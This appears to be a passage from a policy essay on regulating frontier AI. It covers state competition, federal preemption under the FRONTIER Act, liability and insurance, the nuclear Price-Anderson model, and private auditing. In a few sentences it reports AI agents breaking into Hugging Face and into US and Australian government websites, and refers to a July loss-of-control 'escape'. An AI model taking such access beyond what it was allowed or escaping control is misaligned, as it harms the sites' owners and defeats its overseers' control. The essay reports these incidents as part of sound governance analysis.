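Separate regulators may push one another to weaken their rules. If companies can move to the most lenient jurisdiction, governments that want jobs and tax revenue have a reason to relax their rules, a process known as a race to the bottom. American states enforce many federal pollution laws themselves, and in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, David Konisky (2007) found that they adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they compete with for investment. He did not find that they reacted mainly when a rival's leniency put them at a disadvantage, as they should in a race to the bottom. His results therefore support the view that states compete, but not that competition steadily weakened enforcement.

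Strict rules can still push business away. Michael Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that American counties under stricter air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to the laxer counties, so the estimate is a better measure of a local government's incentive to avoid strict rules than of the loss to the country.

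Banking offers more direct evidence about one regulator's mistakes. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, at intervals fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014), uses this rotation to compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The paper attributes the leniency partly to the weight state supervisors gave to local economic conditions, and finds no support for the suspicion that officials were hoping for jobs at banks. The study supports having a second regulator, since federal examiners caught weaknesses that state examiners let pass. It also shows that regulators applying identical rules can be lenient for ordinary local reasons,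 even when no one has captured them.

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's rules on car emissions. Manufacturers would not give up so large a market, and once they had learned to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. RAISE relies on the same mechanism. It covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so a developer could escape it only by giving up its New York customers, not by moving its headquarters to another state. The law has much less influence over a developer that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only internally, or one that releases open weights and has no sales in New York to lose.

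Companies complain more about the cost of following many different rules than about lax ones. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate rests mostly on the group's own assumptions about growth. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument when he points to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*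 (Keith, 2026) reports that he also warns that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair objection to many of the 131 laws but a weak one to RAISE, whose heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue.

### The dispute over federal preemption

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, though there had been several attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband grants. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law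 like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

States have changed course without waiting for the courts. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. EPIC says the new version, which relies on notices, removes important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Formally independent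 regulators are a weaker check on federal mistakes if federal officials can discourage them from acting.

The most important AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and laws protecting minors.

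In exchange, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a power that no state has, to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. Because an order could halt development, it would also protect people outside the United States from an American model. But only the secretary would hold this power, and the bill would make it the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the secretary missed the danger, no other American regulator could issue an equivalent order.

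The bill also corrects a mistake in the state laws. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover an escape like the one in July. Federal legislators could see the states' definitions before writing their own, which is some evidence that legislators benefit from acting after others have. A preemption clause that fixed a single national definition would prevent states from making the next such correction.

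Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. But he objects to a federal proposal that would ban state rules for three years, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as he told the panel that Keith covered. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

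The bill may change from its July version. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may proceed without him, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would let New York or California act on a danger that federal regulators had missed. It would not correct a federal rule that was too strict, and companies might still face several sets of requirements.

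The Clean Air Act strikes a compromise on new cars by barring states from writing their own emission standards but letting California seek permission for stricter ones, which other states may then adopt. Manufacturers therefore face at most two standards, with California's as an alternative to the federal one. A similar rule for AI would preserve some ability to correct a regulator's mistakes at a lower cost than fifty separate laws, though it would depend heavily on the one state that Congress chose.

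Under Trahan's version, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. New York requires faster incident reports than California, but California protects whistleblowers and New York's act does not. A court could compare each law as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods might lead to opposite answers. As of late November, Trahan had released a summary but not the text, which might settle the question.

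## Can liability and insurance restrain catastrophic risk?

Legislators who write rules for frontier models must decide in advance what developers have to do. Liability leaves that decision to the developer. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions, and to take each one that costs less than the harm it prevents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models the choice. A firm that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The total cost to society is

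*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*,

which is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. A firm that must pay the whole loss faces the same sum, so it chooses that level of care out of self-interest, and no official needs to know what the precautions are.

Liability is attractive for AI because developers know much more about their models than governments do. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, uses four considerations to choose between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risks, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what the system costs to run. Developers' better knowledge is a strong argument for using liability to deal with ordinary AI accidents. But firms' limited ability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit are strong arguments against relying on it for catastrophes.

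### What a claimant has to prove

Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose criminals use a model that finds software flaws to shut down a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that a careful developer would have restricted access, and that this failure caused the shutdown. The hospital might not know which model the criminals used, and the developer would hold most of the test results and usage logs. The developer could also argue that the criminals' deliberate act, or a similar model from a competitor, was the real cause.

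Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to trace its loss to the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, activities for which American courts already impose strict liability. Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability, since the claimant has to prove that a product was defective but not always that its maker was careless.

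A negligence rule loses some of liability's main advantage, because a court can't decide whether a developer took reasonable care without deciding which precautions were worth taking. The court therefore faces the knowledge problem after the accident. Strict liability avoids that inquiry. It also makes the developer pay for harm it causes despite being careful, which may persuade it not to build an especially dangerous model at all.

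Contracts can also limit what customers recover. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, courts still let software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, although they stopped accepting similar disclaimers for physical products. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap would not apply to a third party, such as a hospital, that never signed the contract.

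### Where deterrence fails

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it may cause. Suppose a developer's model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million,

so society should want the developer to spend up to $100 million to eliminate the risk. But if the developer has $50 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that. It expects to pay only

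$50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million,

or 5% of the expected loss. A precaution that costs $20 million would be an excellent bargain for everyone except the company that has to buy it.

Shavell found that negligence reduces this problem because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. Suppose a precaution halves the risk, a benefit worth $50 million to society. Under strict liability, it saves the developer half of its $5 million expected liability, so the developer will pay at most $2.5 million for it. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it saves the developer the full $5 million. Negligence therefore doubles the most the developer will spend, but only to a tenth of the precaution's value to society.

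Harm that is hard to trace weakens the incentive further. If victims have an even chance of proving which model caused the harm, the expected payment falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. After the worst disasters, there may be no functioning court or no surviving claimants, in which case the developer would pay nothing, regardless of its assets.

How far developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that a $20 billion judgment would not exhaust Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident but provides little evidence about a $1 trillion one, and much smaller losses than either could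 bankrupt smaller developers.

Shavell discusses several remedies, each with a drawback. The state could require a minimum level of assets, though this would exclude small firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. It could extend liability to a parent company, which helps only if the parent is rich enough and controls what its subsidiary does. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little to lose financially, but at a high cost to society. Direct safety regulation works regardless of a firm's assets, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

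### Charging for catastrophe in smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a developer caused harm that it could pay for, but its conduct also risked harm that nobody could compensate, courts would add punitive damages for the second risk.

Suppose that the conduct behind the one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster also creates a one-in-100 chance of a $100 million accident. If the smaller accident happens, a court would award $100 million to the victims. To charge for the disaster as well, it would add punitive damages of

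$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion,

because the expected disaster loss is $100 million and the court gets only one chance in 100 to collect it. The developer now expects to pay the full $100 million for the disaster risk, and with $50 billion in assets it can afford the award. In theory this restores the incentive that bankruptcy removed.

Such an award would be a hundred times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far beyond a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution, so either the Court would have to make an exception or the award would have to be much smaller. The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000, the awards would be $1 billion and $100 billion, and the second would bankrupt the firm.

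In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that most of his critics doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risk or that his proposal could win political support. A more serious objection, which applies even if both doubts are wrong, is that a developer pays punitive damages only when a smaller accident happens, so it could save money by preventing small accidents while leaving the large risk in place. This would also eliminate warnings that regulators might have learned from. Weil concedes the problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This limit is sensible, but a jury would have to decide how the causes of an accident relate to those of a catastrophe that has never happened. The proposal also fails to charge the developer in advance if the catastrophe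 happens before any smaller accident.

Other legal scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, would use liability mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because developers keep most of the benefits of AI and impose much of the risk on others. But he accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability alone won't produce enough safety research, since a company that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with its competitors. By February 2026, his framework combined punitive damages, strict liability, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

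### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure themselves voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover in the $1 trillion example would be $100 million, of which $95 million would pay for losses the developer would never have borne. Shavell showed that a firm indifferent to risk will buy no cover in this position, which is the economic case for making cover compulsory.

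The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's model, if insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium, every firm takes the right amount of care. If they can't, a fully insured firm takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever it does and never pays for an accident. Economists call this weakening of incentives moral hazard, and it means that compulsory insurance can be worse than none.

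No insurer could write a $1 trillion policy. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion, by Trout's account, and it has to support all their other policies. If the law required the $20 billion of coverage that is commercially feasible, the fair premium would be $2 million. The developer would still have its own $50 billion at stake, so it would bear $7 million of the $100 million expected loss instead of $5 million. For a small developer with $1 billion in assets, the same policy would raise the amount from $100,000 to $2.1 million. A mandate would thus make a much larger proportional difference to small companies than to the richest ones. Neither developer would bear close to the full expected loss, so the mandate's main value for catastrophic risk would have to come from what insurers demand before they sell a policy.

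### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer can inspect its customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover dangerous practices, and use deductibles to make customers pay part of each loss. It can also fund safety research. It will do these things only if it expects claims. A California working group on frontier models suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. In comments on that draft published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025), legal researchers replied that insurance probably won't work unless companies are also legally liable for that harm.

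Fire and car insurance offer encouraging precedents. Fire insurers founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and governments turned many of its codes into law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites both as examples of insurers acting as regulators. But insurers could learn which precautions work because fires and car crashes are frequent, visible and broadly similar from year to year.

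Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI, and its record is poor. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks. Companies concealed incidents, which left insurers short of data. When attackers changed tactics, old data became misleading, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 forced insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed how a company had configured its safeguards. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so improving security often did not lower a company's premium.

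Insurers learned less than they could have even from claims, because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept details of failed safeguards out of the record in case a plaintiff later obtained them. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many of these problems to be worse for AI and would prefer that governments first require incident reports. CSIS accepts most of their account of this history but thinks insurers could do better with good incident data and independent organizations to verify what customers tell them.

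Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is more optimistic, though not about an ordinary insurance market. He would require the few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophic risks, and would encourage a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Without competitors to undercut it, the insurer could insist on inspections. Members of a mutual would also pay for one another's disasters, so each would want the others to be careful.

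A single insurer would answer the complaint about competition, but it would give up much of what makes insurance attractive in a polycentric system. It would apply one view of the danger to every developer, and no other underwriter would be there to catch what its test missed. Its owners would also be the companies it inspects, and they might share the same optimism about their models. Trout's design could still be an improvement, since hardly anyone prices catastrophic risk now, but it is closer to a private central regulator than to a market.

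### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power has used a similar arrangement for almost seventy years. *Catastrophic Liability*, a paper from 2025, considers it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers had made clear that they would not fully cover nuclear plants at a price utilities could pay. Plant owners accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defenses, so claimants do not have to prove negligence. In return, the law caps what the industry pays. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one large reactor:

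| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Industry assessment | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The nuclear industry's total coverage is about $16.3 billion. Reactor owners pay most of it only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full assessment would take more than six years.

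This system gets around the limits of commercial insurance by pooling a whole industry's resources, and it gives each owner a financial stake in safety at other companies' plants. For five frontier developers to create a fund as large as the industry assessment, each would have to commit to paying $3 billion after an accident at any of them. Each developer's share would be large even for a rich company, but would cover only 0.3% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster.

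The claims record for nuclear insurance is reassuring but limited. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers helped evacuated families with living expenses almost immediately and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has ever exhausted the primary insurance, so the industry assessment remains untested. We also can't conclude from this record that liability kept reactors safe, because federal regulators licensed and inspected them throughout.

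Damage from a nuclear accident can exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, by media estimates, and Japan's government had to intervene financially. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers, the industry or the victims should bear any damage above that limit. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry some of the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters say it guarantees victims quicker and more certain payment than an ordinary lawsuit. Both can be right, because the cap trades some deterrence for more dependable compensation.

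CSIS doubts that Congress could simply copy the act for AI. About a hundred reactors operate in known places under one federal regulator, and an accident at one does not cause accidents at the others. A defect in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, and officials would have to determine which losses it had caused. The think tank still recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers. A backstop would protect the economy, but it would add moral hazard unless developers paid for it in proportion to their risk.

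### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most existing business policies do not mention AI, so insurers may be covering AI losses that they never priced. Many insurers have begun to exclude these losses. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that would bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it.

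Specialists offer some of the AI cover that large insurers are withdrawing. Munich Re, a reinsurer, agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it. Armilla covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC writes policies up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. That settlement is five times OpenAI's reported cover, in a case that involved no physical harm.

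OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns to cover itself. A captive sets money aside, but no independent party assesses the risk unless the captive buys reinsurance. Trout would therefore not let a pure captive satisfy an insurance mandate.

Correlated losses explain much of insurers' caution about AI. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year, and rarely more than $130 million. If all the customers rely on the same model and a single fault would make them all claim, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, normally reduce such swings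 by combining risks from many sources, but they can't if the sources all depend on a few models.

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, also sees a lack of information as a problem. It concluded in June 2026 that limited access to the most capable models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." It also found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from over two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, which is much too short for annual policies and questionnaires to keep up.

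The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap, because the company had no contract with OpenAI that might have specified compensation. Hugging Face asked for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis. The Insurance Services Office had confirmed earlier that month that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurance policies that cover a "user" may not apply to an agent acting on its own.

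Exclusions discourage some uses of AI, since many businesses won't take a risk they cannot insure. However, exclusions offer no discount for becoming safer, and they mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the developers who train it. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid might therefore be uninsured whether or not AI was involved.

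### Liability law on both sides of the Atlantic

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it that July. Claimants must rely on national negligence law or on the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software and AI as products and applies to those sold after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under that directive, so if a hospital were attacked, its patients might be able to use it, but the hospital could not.

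American courts are working out the rules case by case. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product-liability claims over an AI companion app after her teenage son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for that purpose. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse a supplier of hiring software of discrimination. These cases could settle questions about defects and responsibility. But the claimants in each case can point to identifiable people and a particular product, which victims of a large anonymous attack may be unable to do.

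Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have held some developers liable for serious harm. Its successor, SB 53, focuses on disclosure, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product-liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work. This would trade deterrence for information, which might suit ordinary professional uses but is a poor exchange where a single failure could be catastrophic.

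### Can a judgment cross a border?

If a German court awards a hospital damages against an American developer, the hospital can collect from the developer's property in Germany. To collect the rest, it must usually ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and state law determines whether that court will. Many states routinely enforce foreign judgments, but not unconditionally. An Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution, but in 2014 a federal judge in New York barred the plaintiffs from enforcing the judgment in the United States after finding that they had obtained it by fraud.

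The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make the enforcement of foreign judgments more predictable. The European Union has joined it, and the United States signed it in 2022, but signing alone does not bind American courts. For physical injury and damage, the convention also generally requires that the act directly causing the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. A German hospital's judgment from a German court might fail that test if the developer made its mistake in California.

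Weil's remedy is especially hard to enforce abroad. The convention lets courts refuse to enforce damages that go beyond compensation, and German courts have refused to enforce American punitive awards. A foreign developer with few American assets might therefore pay for the smaller accident but not for the risk of catastrophe. It is even harder to collect damages from open-weight developers if they earn nothing in the countries where people use their models.

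In 1997, governments adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a cross-border system for nuclear accidents that entered into force in 2015. Each member maintains its own compensation system and contributes to a common fund. Courts in the country where the accident happens hear the claims, and other members recognize their judgments. For an accident in the United States, the fund would add up to about $57 million.

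## Can private standards and auditors regulate across borders?

Companies, professions and civil-society groups use contracts to run standards, certification and auditing across borders, a practice scholars call transnational private regulation. A contract can bind a buyer and a supplier wherever they do business, whereas a court's judgment may have no force in another country. A garment factory in Pakistan may follow a labor standard written in New York because a German retailer prefers suppliers that do.

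### One certificate, from standard to fire

Social Accountability International, a nonprofit in New York, published a private labor standard, SA8000, in 1997. It covers child labor, pay, working hours and safety. The scheme needs no government at any stage. The nonprofit leaves certification to firms approved by a separate accreditation body, and a factory chooses one of these firms and usually pays its fee. If the firm's auditors find a serious fault, the factory must correct it or go without the certificate, and it may then lose customers.

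In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certifier, gave an SA8000 certificate to the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi after a local contractor inspected it. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but a safety audit should catch blocked exits. The scheme's harshest penalty for the factory was withdrawing the certificate. Four years later KiK, the German retailer that was the factory's main customer, agreed to pay about $5 million more to survivors and victims' families.

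The certifier had poor incentives from the start. A certifier known for strictness risks losing clients to a more lenient competitor, and a retailer that wants cheap clothes has little reason to seek an audit that finds problems.

### How a weak public body can steer private ones

Public bodies sometimes try to improve private schemes without taking them over. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl call this orchestration in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). In their account, an orchestrator, such as a UN agency, supports an intermediary, such as a nonprofit, which influences the targets, usually companies or states. The orchestrator can't give the intermediary orders, so it looks for one that already shares its aims and offers it money, expertise or public endorsement. In delegation, by contrast, the public body can normally overrule or dismiss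 its agent.

The UN Environment Programme had no power to make companies disclose their pollution. In the late 1990s it helped Ceres, a Boston nonprofit, build up the Global Reporting Initiative, and lent it the UN's name. The initiative wrote guidelines for reporting on environmental and social performance, and thousands of companies adopted them. But reporting pollution doesn't reduce it, and a company that ignored the guidelines faced no penalty unless its investors or government cared. In 2014, after years of voluntary reporting, the European Union adopted a directive requiring large companies to publish non-financial reports.

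Orchestration depends on finding an intermediary that shares the orchestrator's goals. Such an intermediary is hard to find in an industry where the only organizations with enough expertise belong to the companies they would have to restrain.

### Chemicals, reactors and smokestacks

After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of self-regulatory codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with what a plant of that size and type would normally emit. On this measure, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

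Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which could distort the comparison. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Yet their companion study of accidents, which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that the program reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A plausible explanation is that companies had more reason to prevent accidents, which damage their own plants, than to cut pollution, which harms their neighbors. The association did not require outside audits in those years.

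American nuclear operators created a stronger system in 1979 when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other plants to inspect each site about every two years, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they care because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against them all. The plants' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

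INPO still needed the government's power to shut plants down. For years it criticized Philadelphia Electric's management of the Peach Bottom plant without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the company needed the commission's permission to restart.

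Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Nobody knows how much of the drop INPO caused, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same period and there were no reactors outside INPO for comparison. In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators extended peer review to other countries through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which has no world regulator backing it. The association made its reviews more frequent and added plant design to their scope only after the Fukushima disaster.

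The best evidence about auditors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire a private firm to audit their pollution every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and left about half of them under the existing rules, so that each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other half they made several changes together:

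- they assigned auditors at random;
- they paid them a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so better hiring does not fully explain the difference. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations among plants under the new rules, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

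The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a legal duty to hire an auditor can produce almost useless reports. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator received them and could close a plant. The re-measurement will be harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

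### What AI developers check for themselves

Frontier developers have mostly written their own standards. Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and commits the company to stronger safeguards before it deploys or continues developing a model with those capabilities. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed one of the thresholds, and can amend the framework.

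Anthropic's original policy included a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is reasonable in that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but that was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge, and customers and regulators had no way to enforce it. The earlier policy did change Anthropic's behavior, leading it to apply stricter security and misuse protections to a new model in May 2025. Those protections were far less burdensome than halting development, and under competition Anthropic dropped its most burdensome commitment.

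The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, shares information about threats and publishes guidance on testing. It resembles Responsible Care more than INPO because it doesn't grade or punish its members.

Companies can get outside certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. Two international standards organizations wrote it, national bodies accredit the certifiers, and a company hires an accredited certifier to check how it manages AI. The auditor looks for assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and a procedure for correcting mistakes. A company can meet all these requirements and still release a dangerous model, because the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities.

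Specialist evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, test the models themselves, usually with access that the developer has agreed to give. They can expose serious failures that the developer has missed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed. Görgen adds that OpenAI learned in August of another intrusion, into an Australian government health site, but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, through a public mailbox. Even when evaluators find a problem quickly, they may have no way to make the company report it.

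### Licensing private regulators

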